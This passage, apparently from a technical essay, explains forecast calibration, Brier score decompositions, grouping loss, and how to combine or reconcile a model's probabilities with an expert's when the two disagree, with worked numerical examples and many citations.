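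The opposite mistake is to treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant et al.) describes lower Brier scores as better calibration, but its baseline, a random guess stated with 25% confidence, is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Since uncertainty cannot exceed 0.25, the model's calibration error must have exceeded its resolution by at least 0.117, so it was in fact badly calibrated.

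Two of the best scores were nearly equal, at 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.105 for the human volunteer. They chose their own answers, so the "base rate" for each is the share they got right, 82.7% for the model and 70.5% for the volunteer, which gives uncertainty terms of 0.143 and 0.208. Varying their confidence between questions, instead of stating their overall accuracy on every one, improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and the model's by only 0.040. The model's good score came mostly from getting more answers right, while the volunteer was better at recognising which answers were likely to be wrong.

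### Which calibrated forecaster knows more

Among calibrated forecasters, the better informed should rank higher. DeGroot and Fienberg make this precise with an ordering they call refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could imitate the second by adding randomness to the first one's forecasts.

For example, B is more refined than a calibrated forecaster who says only 70% or 30%. That forecaster can be imitated by randomly replacing each of B's 90% forecasts with 70% three times in four and 30% otherwise, and each 10% with 30% three times in four and 70% otherwise. Of the claims that then receive 70%, three-quarters have a 90% chance of being true and one-quarter have a 10% chance, which averages to 70%. Adding randomness to the 70% and 30% forecasts can't recover B's. The least refined forecaster, like A, always states the base rate, and the most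 refined always says 0% or 100% and is always right.

The idea comes from the mathematician David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments in the early 1950s. An experiment here is anything whose result depends on an unknown fact. Blackwell called one experiment sufficient for another if someone could simulate the second from the results of the first without knowing the fact. He showed that this holds exactly when every decision maker can do at least as well with the first experiment as with the second.

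Here the unknown fact is whether the claim is true, and the result is the probability the forecaster states. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that refinement and sufficiency are equivalent for calibrated forecasters. Among them, a more refined forecaster therefore dominates a less refined one on the Murphy diagram. Sufficiency also applies to uncalibrated forecasters. B and C are sufficient for each other because relabeling one's numbers gives the other's.

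Many pairs of forecasters have no such order. Suppose D uses different evidence about the same claims. It assigns a probability of 100% to 30% of them, 0% to another 30% and 50% to the rest, and it is calibrated. D's Brier score is 0.10, slightly worse than B's 0.09, but its log score is 0.28, better than B's 0.33. D is better for someone who needs near-certainty before acting, and B is better for someone who should act when the probability is above 60%. Foster and Hart construct a similar example, in which the Brier and spherical scores rank two perfectly calibrated forecasters in opposite orders. So no single ranking of forecasters by resolution holds for all users.

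Even a clearly more refined forecaster may lack information that the other has. DeGroot and Fienberg show that a model is sufficient for the pair, meaning the model and the experts together, only if the experts' forecast adds nothing once the model's is known. Yang and colleagues had to assume this condition in their proof about betting returns. Checking it requires a record of both forecasts on each claim, whereas separate records are enough to show that the model is more refined.

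Averaging the forecasts of two calibrated forecasters does not necessarily produce calibrated forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg average a forecaster who is always right with one who always states the base rate. If the base rate is 50%, the average is 75% for every true claim and 25% for every false one. Someone who averages a calibrated expert's forecasts with a calibrated model's can therefore end up with badly calibrated ones.

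### Errors from bins and small samples

Murphy's formula assumes that a forecaster repeats the same few probabilities. When researchers group forecasts into bins instead, the terms can be wrong. In the earlier bin, which mixed claims rated 61% and 69%, the real calibration error is 0.036, but the binned figure is zero. Binning also leaves out 0.0225 of resolution, because it merges shares of 80% and 50% into 65%.

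Murphy's terms for this bin add up to 0.2275, but the actual Brier score is 0.2411. Siegert explains that they differ because the binned calculation scores an imaginary forecaster who states the average of each bin. The terms do add up if the calibration error is calculated as the score of the original forecasts minus the score after every forecast in the bin is changed to 65%. But this difference, 0.0136, still understates the real error, because changing them all to 65% corrects the forecasts only crudely.

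Using many narrow bins causes the opposite problem. In a group of n claims that each have probability p, the share that comes true differs from p by chance, with an expected squared difference of p(1 − p)/n. For the record of 100 claims, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore have an expected calibration error of 0.0070. The measured figure was 0.0065, so that record contains no real evidence of miscalibration.

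Chance inflates measured resolution too. In the extreme case, every claim has its own group, each share is 0% or 100%, and recalibration appears to make the forecasts perfect. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that decomposing the score from a finite record overstates how much recalibration could improve it. Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting the correction on one set of claims and testing it on another.

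### Bias, information and noise

If a model gives different probabilities when asked the same question repeatedly, the random variation raises its calibration error and lowers its resolution. Neither term measures how much of the loss averaging several answers would remove. In 2021, Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers proposed an alternative model that estimates this part separately. In it, bias is a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low, information is the variation in forecasts that follows the outcomes, and noise is the variation that does not.

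Using this method, Turtel and colleagues found that training on the spherical and Beta(8,8) scores made the forecasts noisier than the untrained model's, which cancelled part of the gain from lower bias and better information. The method also assumes that normally distributed signals underlie the forecasts. The changes it attributes to bias, information and noise add up to the improvement that the statistical model implies. In this study, that figure differed from the observed improvement by one to two percent of the untrained model's Brier score.

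### Different probabilities behind the same number

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns some people a 60% risk of cancer. Half of them might have a 100% risk and the other half a 20% risk. The classifier is then right about the group's average, even though nobody in the group has a 60% risk.

They measure such differences with the *grouping loss*. Let π be the true probability of a claim given all the information in the model's input, such as a patient's full record. With p for the stated probability and f for the share that comes true among claims given p, the expected Brier score is

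$$\mathbb{E}[(p-f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f-\pi)^2] + \mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]$$

The middle term, the grouping loss, is 0.16 in the cancer example. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, work out the case of forecaster A, who says 50% whether the true probability is 90% or 10%. A's grouping loss is also 0.16, which equals the resolution that B has and A lacks. The remaining 0.09 is irreducible only for someone limited to the same input. More information might separate B's 90% claims into some that are nearly certain and others that are not.

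For a given set of claims and inputs, any gain in resolution reduces the grouping loss by an equal amount. But we can't tell from the resolution how much grouping loss remains, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from excellent probabilities for unpredictable events or poor ones for predictable events.

Researchers have found a way to estimate a minimum for how much the true probabilities vary among cases with the same stated confidence. An algorithm uses half of the data to divide the cases in each confidence bin into regions by their other features. The researchers then use the other half to compare the share of correct answers across regions. If the shares differ by more than chance would explain, the bin must contain cases with different true probabilities. Binning inflates this estimate because it mixes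 cases with different stated confidence, so the researchers subtract that part.

The researchers tested 15 image classifiers on 30,000 unusual pictures of everyday categories, including paintings, toys and tattoos. Most had substantial grouping loss, which remained after recalibration. One recalibrated model, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the rest. On ordinary photographs of the kind used in training, they found little or no grouping loss.

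A language model, BART, showed a similar pattern when judging whether a question belonged to a stated topic. The researchers found grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning, but no evidence of it on the five that were included. These models are much older and smaller than today's. The method can also miss differences that its regions don't capture, so finding no grouping loss is weak evidence that there is none. Still, both experiments suggest that calibration on familiar material is a poor guide to individual probabilities on unfamiliar material. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the study of grouping loss to language models that generate text.

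The regions in these experiments came from features of the image or the question. An expert's opinion can divide a bin in the same way, even when the model had no access to that opinion.

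## Why average calibration can fail where model and expert disagree

Suppose a model judges yes-or-no claims, half of which are true. It is right 80% of the time, for true and false claims alike, and always states 80% confidence in its verdict, so it is calibrated. An expert who judges the same claims is right 70% of the time and always states 70%. Their errors are independent, so the expert does no worse than usual on the claims the model gets wrong. Multiplying the rates gives four kinds of claim:

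| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 56% | 24% |
| Model wrong | 14% | 6% |

The model and the expert agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 62% of the time. The model is right on 56/62 of those claims, or 90%. On the 38% where they disagree, it is right on only 24/38, or 63%. The average is still 0.62 × 90% + 0.38 × 63% = 80%. A reliability diagram would therefore put the model exactly on the diagonal, but for anyone who knows the expert's verdict, 80% is the wrong probability for every claim.

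The effect is larger with a better expert. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the two disagree on 26% of claims, and the model is right on only 8/26 of those, or 31%, even though its overall calibration hasn't changed. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) considers the worst case, in which the expert's private information reveals the answer and the model's data are uninformative. A calibrated model then assigns every claim the base rate as its probability, while the expert knows which claims are true.

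The expert is miscalibrated on the same claims for the same reason. The expert is right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the model agrees and 37% when it disagrees. When two verdicts conflict, exactly one is right, so their probabilities of being right must add up to 100%. Here the stated confidences add up to 150%, so at least one source must be overconfident on the disagreements, and in this example both are.

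### Adding the evidence in log odds

A 70% confidence that a claim is false is a 30% probability that it is true, so a claim that the model accepts and the first expert rejects is the familiar case of 80% against 30%. The answer of 63% comes from a general rule. Let p be the model's probability, q the expert's and π the probability before either adds any evidence. If both are calibrated and their evidence is independent once the truth of the claim is fixed, the probability r that takes account of both is

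$$\operatorname{logit}(r) = \operatorname{logit}(p) + \operatorname{logit}(q) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Taking the logit, or log odds, turns multiplying odds into adding. Each forecast combines the starting odds with the forecaster's own evidence. Adding the two logits counts the starting odds twice, so the rule subtracts their logit once. Even starting odds have a logit of zero, so the result is 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539, which converts to a probability of 63%.

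*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) defends this rule as a shortcut for people who cannot do the full Bayesian calculation. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use it to settle disagreements between experts, because it effectively pools the evidence behind their opinions.

The rule also shows how far off the model's probability is. In log odds, the correction is logit(q) − logit(π), so its direction depends on whether the expert's probability q is above or below the base rate π. An expert who gives a 30% probability to something that happens 10% of the time has found evidence for it. The right probability is then 94%, higher than either the model's forecast or the expert's. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy, which averaging the two forecasts can never produce.

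### Shared evidence

A model and an expert have usually read some of the same things. If both saw a report that raises the probability to 60%, the report is already in both forecasts, and the rule would count it twice. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by changing the starting point. They imagine people who pool what they know, agree on a probability, and then go off separately to gather more evidence. The agreed probability takes the place of π. For a model at 80% and an expert at 30%, the result depends heavily on it:

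| Probability on the shared evidence alone | Probability given both forecasts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 30% |

The model's 80% stands in the second row because the expert has added nothing to the shared evidence, and the expert's 30% stands in the last row because the model has added nothing. The probability in the left-hand column is hard to get because nobody normally states it. In the quarterback example from the start, someone would have to work out what probability the public reports alone supported.

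The same problem arises among the experts on a panel, who may share evidence with each other. Starting from even odds, two experts who each reach 30% on independent evidence would lower the model's 80% to 42%, and ten would lower it to less than 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same evidence, they count as one expert and lower it only to 63%. Easwaran and colleagues suggest weighting each opinion to reflect this overlap, so that five experts who together know as much as three independent ones get a weight of 3/5 each. They leave open whether any simple formula can handle such correlations in general.

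In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model already makes perfect use of an image, combining it with an informative human label for the same image while wrongly assuming independence makes its probabilities worse. When they combined human labels with better and worse calibrated versions of an image classifier, the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination.

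A second experiment, on pictures of skin lesions, used another model to simulate the human. When the simulated human had only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination. But when it had only the same image as the classifier, the worst-calibrated classifier gave the most accurate combination.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists made this mistake too, treating an AI's predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

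### Correlated errors

For plain verdicts, there is an easier way to see the effect of correlation. When two sources disagree about a yes-or-no claim, exactly one is right. The share of claims on which only the model is right, minus the share on which only the expert is right, must equal the difference between their overall accuracies. If a and b are the accuracies of the model and the expert, and D is the share of claims on which they disagree, then

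$$\text{share of disagreements on which the model is right} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2D}$$

In the first example this is 0.5 + 0.10/0.76, or 63%. The formula does not assume independence. It allows for any correlation through D, which anyone can count before learning a single outcome. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, the possibilities are:

| Relation between the errors | Disagree | Model right when they agree | Model right when they disagree |
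|---|---|---|---|
| Never both wrong | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| Independent | 38% | 90% | 63% |
| Expert adds nothing | 17% | 80% | 80% |
| Expert wrong whenever the model is | 10% | 78% | 100% |

The more the expert's errors overlap with the model's, the less worrying the expert's dissent is. In the third row, the expert works from evidence the model has already fully used, and disagrees with the model at random one time in six. In the last row, the expert makes all of the model's mistakes and some others, so disagreement is a sign that the model is right.

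The formula also shows that the source with the higher overall accuracy is right in more than half of the disagreements, whatever the correlation. That is a reason to prefer the more accurate source's verdict on average, but not to accept the stated 80%.

In practice, the overlap between model and human errors seems to vary widely. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-5's errors and human forecasters' errors on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments.

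The 0.96 correlation calls for caution because Byun and Wilder measured errors as distances from the outcome, so events that nobody could have predicted produce errors in both sets of forecasts. Two forecasters who always say 50% would have a correlation of 1. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from always saying 50%, so they may be a poor guide to how a competent expert's errors relate to the model's.

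Byun and Wilder also ask when someone who doesn't know how good an AI is can still be sure of benefiting from it. In their basic model, people can be sure if the AI's predictions have a known minimum relationship to the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own. If the errors are positively correlated, this holds only when the overlap is small compared with the AI's accuracy and the noise in the person's own judgement. Prompting the model to reason differently from people usually failed to make the correlation negative.

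Separate calibration records for the model and the expert also don't show how likely a claim is to be true when the two disagree. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that the combination of two forecasts can contain information that neither has alone. Suppose each source says 60% half the time and 40% the other half, and all four combinations are equally common. The claims could come true 40% of the time when both say 60%, 80% of the time when they disagree, and never when both say 40%. Each source would be perfectly calibrated, yet when they disagreed, the correct probability would be higher than either forecast.

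### When the model's number survives

A calibrated model's probability is still right when an expert disagrees if the expert's opinion adds nothing to the information the model already has. The strongest version of this condition is that the model has all the relevant evidence the expert has and uses it correctly. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) calls such a forecaster "cross-ideal", meaning that its probability is the one that follows from everyone's combined information. A weaker condition, that the expert's stated probability adds nothing, can be tested on past forecasts.

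Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who share what they know and agree on a probability. One then collects more evidence while the other stays at home. When the first person returns with a new probability, the other should adopt it, because the first now knows everything the other does and more.

If a panel of experts has published its reasons for a 30% forecast, and the model has read them, the forecast may well add nothing to the information the model already has. A model that has seen a market price in its prompt could still give the price too little weight, and it may not have the evidence that moved the price. A model that has read only last month's reasons also lacks the information that made the experts change their minds yesterday.

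The condition is much less plausible when the expert has private data or has examined a patient. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows things about them that no medical AI does. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI lacked. A system that has only the model's inputs can't distinguish between two patients whose inputs are identical, even if the doctor knows something more about one of them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call such cases algorithmically indistinguishable. They found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement could still improve predictions for particular cases identifiable in advance.

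Experts may also know things they cannot write down. Easwaran and colleagues mention chicken-sexers, who according to philosophical lore can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot explain how. Two of them looking at the same chick might be responding to different cues. A model trained on everything a chicken-sexer ever wrote would still lack the knowledge the chicken-sexer uses to tell the chicks apart.

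Experts show some of this know-how even when they and the model see the same text. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written case descriptions. Four of the five models beat the average physician. But when a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, depending on the model. Physicians named it in 51% of all cases, so their errors only partly overlapped with the models' errors. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and physicians may have less to add to newer ones.

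### Picking the largest gaps

People who study disagreements usually start with the biggest ones, where a model's probabilities are likely to be furthest off. If the starting odds are even and the model and expert have independent evidence, a model's 80% is exactly right when the expert says 50%, 17 points too high when the expert says 30%, and 49 points too high when the expert says 10%. Raising the threshold for what counts as a disagreement therefore leaves fewer claims and makes the model look worse on them.

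The effect can occur even if the model is calibrated on average. Suppose the expert is the earlier forecaster B, who gives each claim 90% or 10%, and the model is B's calibrated but noisy imitator, which gives 70% or 30%. The expert gives only 10% to a quarter of the claims that the model puts at 70%. Selecting gaps of more than 50 points leaves only the claims where noise put the model's forecast on the opposite side of 50% from the expert's. Among those claims, the ones the model puts at 70% come true 10% of the time.

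If the expert were the noisy copy instead, selecting the cases where the two disagree would pick out the expert's errors, and the model's numbers would stay calibrated. In most real cases both have some noise, so a large gap is evidence that at least one of them is badly wrong but doesn't show which. The models' own errors may explain why they lost many of the extreme bets against a prediction market described earlier.

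Very large gaps should also be rare. Suppose one source gives a claim a probability of at most 10% and the other gives it at least 90%. One of them must be wrong, and a calibrated source is wrong at most 10% of the time when it is that confident. Each source can therefore be wrong in this way on at most 10% of all claims, so if both are calibrated, gaps this large can occur on at most 20%. If a model and a panel differ this much more often, at least one of them is miscalibrated overall. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (2019) studies this problem for people who start with the same probabilities and receive different information, and *Contradictory predictions* (2019) proves the exact limit.

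Part of a gap between the model and the expert may be noise in the model's answers. Averaging several answers to each question before measuring the gaps reduces this noise, but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time.

### Whether to trust a much better model anyway

Poor calibration where the model and expert disagree may matter little if the model is far more accurate overall. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, the expert is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right 89% of the time, so someone who has to follow one of them should clearly follow the model.

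The reply is correct about that choice, but the stated 95% is still wrong. The model fails on 11% of the disagreements, more than twice the 5% implied by its stated confidence. Improving the model doesn't remove this discrepancy. If the model and the expert have independent evidence and the starting odds are even, this expert's disagreement multiplies the odds that the model is wrong by 7/3, whether the model's accuracy is 80% or 99%. At 99%, the failure rate rises from 1% to 2.3%. That increase would rarely change a bet on a football transfer, but it could change whether a hospital repeats a test before surgery.

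The average can also hide cases where the user should always trust the expert. Suppose the expert has decisive private information on one claim in ten and is always right about those, but is right on only two-thirds of the rest. The expert's overall accuracy is still 70%, and the model is still right on 89% of all disagreements, so a user who knows only the two accuracies would side with the model every time. But the model is wrong on every disagreement where the expert has the private information, and right on 90% of the others.

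Whether to trust the expert over the model on a particular claim therefore depends on whether the expert has relevant evidence that the model lacks. Neither the expert's average accuracy nor the amount the model has read shows this, but sometimes asking the expert is enough to find out. A doctor who says "the biopsy came back this morning" has given a reason to abandon the model's estimate, while one who cites a trial the model has already taken into account has given a much weaker one.

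When experts can't explain their reasons, past cases can show whether their opinions usually add information beyond the model's probability. They do if, among claims to which the model gave the same probability, the ones the experts doubted came true less often. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) turns a similar question into a statistical test and applies it to emergency physicians and a standard risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. It argues for having experts work with an algorithm even where the algorithm easily outperforms them.

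## Formal tests of calibration given another forecaster's opinion

To find out whether a model's 80% is still right when the experts say 30%, you can collect past claims on which they gave those two numbers and count how many came true. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, formalized this test as cross-calibration. In their example, one forecaster puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and another at 30%. The ordinary calibration test groups periods by one forecaster's number alone, whereas cross-calibration groups them by the pair of numbers and checks how often unemployment rose in each group.

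In the formal version, each forecaster names one of n equal intervals for each event, such as 70% to 80%. A forecaster passes if, for every pair of intervals that keeps recurring, the share of events that happen ends up inside the interval that the forecaster named. With exact probabilities, where p is the model's, q is the experts' and o is the outcome, the model passes if

$$\mathbb{E}[o \mid p, q] = p$$

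Cross-calibration combines ordinary calibration with the assumption that Yang and colleagues needed for their betting proof, that q adds no information about the outcome once p is known. A model can meet either condition without the other. If 60% of the claims it gives an 80% probability come true, whatever the experts say, the experts' opinions add nothing but the model is miscalibrated. If 80% of those claims come true on average but only 63% do when an expert dissents, as in the earlier two-source example, the model is calibrated but not cross-calibrated.

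### How an ignorant forecaster can pass the ordinary test

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the ordinary calibration test by choosing forecasts partly at random. No fixed rule guarantees a pass, because the weather might be dry whenever the rule gives at least a 50% chance of rain and wet whenever it gives less. But the weather can't depend in this way on a random choice the forecaster hasn't made yet.

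Sergiu Hart found a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against nature over a fixed number of days. If forecasters knew nature's strategy, they could state the true probability each day, rounded to a grid, and would be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games between two opponents, then implies that forecasters who don't know nature's strategy can do equally well with some randomised strategy.

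Feinberg and Stewart cite later proofs that stricter tests of a single forecaster have the same weakness. Foster and Hart add that a randomised procedure can remove another forecaster's calibration error and still be calibrated itself.

Cross-calibration is much harder to fake if one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. Feinberg and Stewart prove that this forecaster passes with probability one, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster can also pass, but only by staying close to the true probabilities from some point on. Any given strategy achieves this for only a topologically small set of the ways the world might work, which is not necessarily an improbable set. The result also assumes that somebody knows the true probabilities, which is rarely true when a model disagrees with a panel.

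### Why two forecasters who pass cannot keep disagreeing

One consequence of the definition needs no such assumption. Suppose the model and the experts both pass, and a particular pair of intervals keeps recurring. The events with that pair have only one share that happened. Since the model passes, the share must end up in the model's interval, and since the experts pass, it must also end up in theirs. The two intervals must therefore be the same or touch at an endpoint. With ten intervals, forecasts more than 20 points apart can occur only finitely often. With exact probabilities, the proof is a single line:

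$$p = \mathbb{E}[o \mid p, q] = q$$

If a model repeatedly gives 80% to claims that a panel gives 30%, at least one of them fails the test. If 60% of those claims come true, both fail.

Passing also guarantees a better score. Strähl and Ziegel show that a cross-calibrated forecaster is automatically the sharpest, meaning that its forecasts are the most informative of those compared. For the Brier score, the advantage has a simple size:

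$$\mathbb{E}[(q-o)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p-o)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(q-p)^2]$$

The remaining term in the expanded square averages to zero because outcomes average p for every pair of forecasts. A cross-calibrated model that said 80% when the experts said 30% would beat them by 0.25 on those claims. In the running example, 60% of the claims came true, so the model's lead was only 0.05.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) note in *On comparison of expert* that cross-calibration can rank two forecasters only if one passes and the other doesn't, so it doesn't show which to prefer when both fail. Their later paper, *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), instead compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. The first forecaster's rating is its probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities.

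Suppose the chance of rain is 50% each day, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 10%. If it rains on five of ten days, the sequence is about 135 times as probable under the 60% forecasts as under the 10% forecasts. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the forecasters' total log scores. A rating based on the ratio gives the first forecaster 99%. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this is essentially the only rating with three properties they consider natural, including equal treatment of the two forecasters. But the first forecaster is still ten percentage points too high every day, so the rating is a reason to prefer that forecaster to the other, not to adopt the 60% forecast.

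### Diagnostics and the Bank of England's forecasts

Checking every pair of forecasts takes a lot of data. Even with five intervals, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities passed only 11% of the time after 10,000 events in a simulation by Strähl and Ziegel, because some pairs were so rare. They suggest sorting the claims into a few groups by the other forecaster's opinion and drawing a separate calibration curve for each. If a model is cross-calibrated, its curve lies on the diagonal in every group, apart from random variation.

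They also developed statistical tests for forecasts of quantities, such as next quarter's inflation. Each forecast gives a range of values with their probabilities, so each outcome has a position within it. An outcome is at position 0.9 if the forecaster gave a 90% probability to lower values. If the forecasts are calibrated, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cross-calibration also requires that the other forecaster's forecasts don't help predict the positions. One of the tests checks this with a regression, which uses all the data at once instead of splitting it into pairs.

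Strähl and Ziegel applied the tests to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts for one quarter ahead. The competing forecasts came from a statistical model that predicts each quarter's inflation from the previous quarter's, fitted to the last six quarters. They analysed retail prices without mortgage interest (RPIX) and consumer prices (CPI) separately, with 45 forecasts for each. The table shows p-values from the regression test, where a low value is evidence against calibration of the kind tested.

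| Forecasts tested | Calibrated given | RPIX, 1993–2004 | CPI, 2004–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | nothing else | 0.68 | 0.020 |
| Bank | the simple model's forecast | 0.37 | 0.025 |
| Simple model | nothing else | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Simple model | the Bank's forecast | 0.049 | below 0.0001 |

In the earlier period, the Bank's forecasts passed both tests in the table but failed a stricter one that also took account of the Bank's own forecast. In the later period, they were miscalibrated even when tested on their own. The simple model failed throughout. Its CPI errors showed no consistent direction on their own, but the Bank's forecasts strongly predicted them. For RPIX, neither the Bank's forecasts nor the model's predicted the model's errors alone, but the two together did, which suggests that the difference between the two forecasts was informative.

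The human experts did better than the model here, but the model was a weak comparison. With 45 forecasts, the Bank's passing the tests is only modest evidence that the model's forecasts added no useful information to the Bank's own.

### Calibration on chosen sets of claims

An evaluator can check calibration on the groups of claims that matter most, such as those the experts dispute, instead of on every pair of forecasts. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call a model multicalibrated if, within every group in a given family, about a fraction p of the claims it gives probability p come true.

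Multicalibration was introduced to prevent unfair predictions. A lender could give every applicant from a poor community that community's average probability of repaying. The predictions would be calibrated on the community as a whole, but far too low for its well-qualified members. Checking calibration separately on the well-qualified applicants exposes the error.

A set can be in the family only if it is large enough for the data to reveal an error and some manageable computation can tell which cases belong to it from the information available when the prediction is made. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts of 80% rain in one city and 20% in another, both calibrated. The mayor of the wetter city complains that its sunny days got higher forecasts of rain than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance, so they cannot be one of the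 sets. For the same reason, neither can "the claims the model gets wrong".

A model can be calibrated on the cases where it disagrees with experts, provided that someone records the experts' probability before the outcome and gives it to the procedure that adjusts the model. The model's usual inputs are not enough unless the experts' probability can be inferred from them.

Claims on which the experts' forecast is higher than the model's also need a separate set from claims on which it is lower. Suppose a model assigns 50% to some claims, and the experts assign 20% to half of them and 80% to the other half. If 35% of the first half and 65% of the second come true, the model is perfectly calibrated on the disagreement set as a whole, but its forecasts are 15 points too high on the first half and 15 points too low on the second. With a separate set for each probability the experts might state,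 multicalibration is the same as cross-calibration, except that it permits a small error.

Adjusting a model in this way need not make it less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that anyone with enough labelled data can turn an existing predictor into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is no worse. But adjusting the model's probabilities can change which claims count as disagreements, so whoever adjusts them must either define the set of disagreements by the original forecasts or recompute it after each change.

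### Reconciling two sets of forecasts

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give a procedure that finds the disagreements again at every step. They wrote it for two statistical models, but it also works on a model's and a panel's recorded probabilities. The user chooses a gap ε that counts as a disagreement and a share α of claims on which disagreement is tolerable, and then proceeds as follows:

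1. Find the claims on which the two forecasts differ by more than ε. Separate those where the model is higher from those where the experts are higher.
2. In each part, compare the share of claims that came true with the model's average forecast and with the experts' average forecast.
3. This gives up to four errors. Square each one, multiply it by the share of all claims that lie in that part, and pick the largest result.
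4. Correct that error by adding the same amount to all of that forecaster's probabilities in that part.
5. Repeat until the forecasts differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the claims.

Suppose the model and the experts agree on 900 of 1,000 claims. On the other 100, the model's forecast is 80%, the experts' forecast is 30%, and 60 of the claims come true. The model is 20 points too high and the experts are 30 points too low. Weighted by the share of claims in dispute, the squared errors are 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 for the model and 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 for the experts, so the procedure first raises the experts' forecasts to 60%. If ε is 10 points, the model's 80% still counts as a disagreement with the experts' 60%, and the next round lowers it to 60%.

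If two forecasters still disagree widely on many claims, at least one of them must be wrong on average over some group of those claims. When their forecasts differ by more than ε on a share α of all claims, one forecaster is higher by more than ε on at least a share α/2 of all claims. On those claims, the two average forecasts are at least ε apart, so at least one is ε/2 or more from the share of those claims that came true. The largest squared error, weighted by the share of claims it covers, is therefore at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8.

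Correcting the error always lowers that forecaster's Brier score. If f is the forecast and Δ is the amount by which the share that came true exceeds the average forecast, the improvement within the part is

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-o)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(f+\Delta-o)^2] = 2\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[o-f] - \Delta^2 = \Delta^2$$

because the average of o − f is Δ. The improvement over all claims is Δ² times the part's share of them. In the example, the experts' Brier score falls by 0.009 and the model's by 0.004, exactly the figures used to choose the corrections.

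The procedure has to stop because each round improves a Brier score by a guaranteed minimum, and a Brier score cannot fall below zero. Roth and colleagues round each correction to a grid, which helps the results carry over to new cases but halves the guaranteed improvement to αε²/16. With starting scores B₁ and B₂, the number of rounds is at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²). If both scores are 0.2, ε is 10 points and α is 5%, the limit is 12,800 rounds, although the example needed only two.

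The results apply to new claims only if the user has enough outcomes that neither the experts nor the model has already learned from. The corrections adjust the recorded forecasts, for example by adding 30 points when the experts' forecast is 30% and the model's is 80%, so they would have to change if the experts learned to adjust their own forecasts.

Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure produces agreement, not necessarily truth. If the model and the experts both assign 80% to claims of which only 60% come true, the procedure finds no disagreement and corrects nothing. It also corrects averages over a whole part of the disagreement set. It can be modified to correct each pair of probabilities separately, and Roth and colleagues point out that the result would be cross-calibrated.

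A few disagreements may also remain at the end. Roth and colleagues suggest devoting more time and expertise to these, perhaps by referring them to a panel of experts. That is a sensible way to settle a dispute between two models, but it isn't neutral when experts are one of the parties.

### When the user is the other forecaster

A doctor or loan officer who consults a model usually already has an opinion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, ask whether calibrated probabilities are enough for such a user. They assume that a rational user who would act at given levels of their own and the AI's confidence would also act if both were higher.

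They prove that in some situations no user of this kind can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated. In the following invented example, the four combinations are equally common and the table shows how many claims come true.

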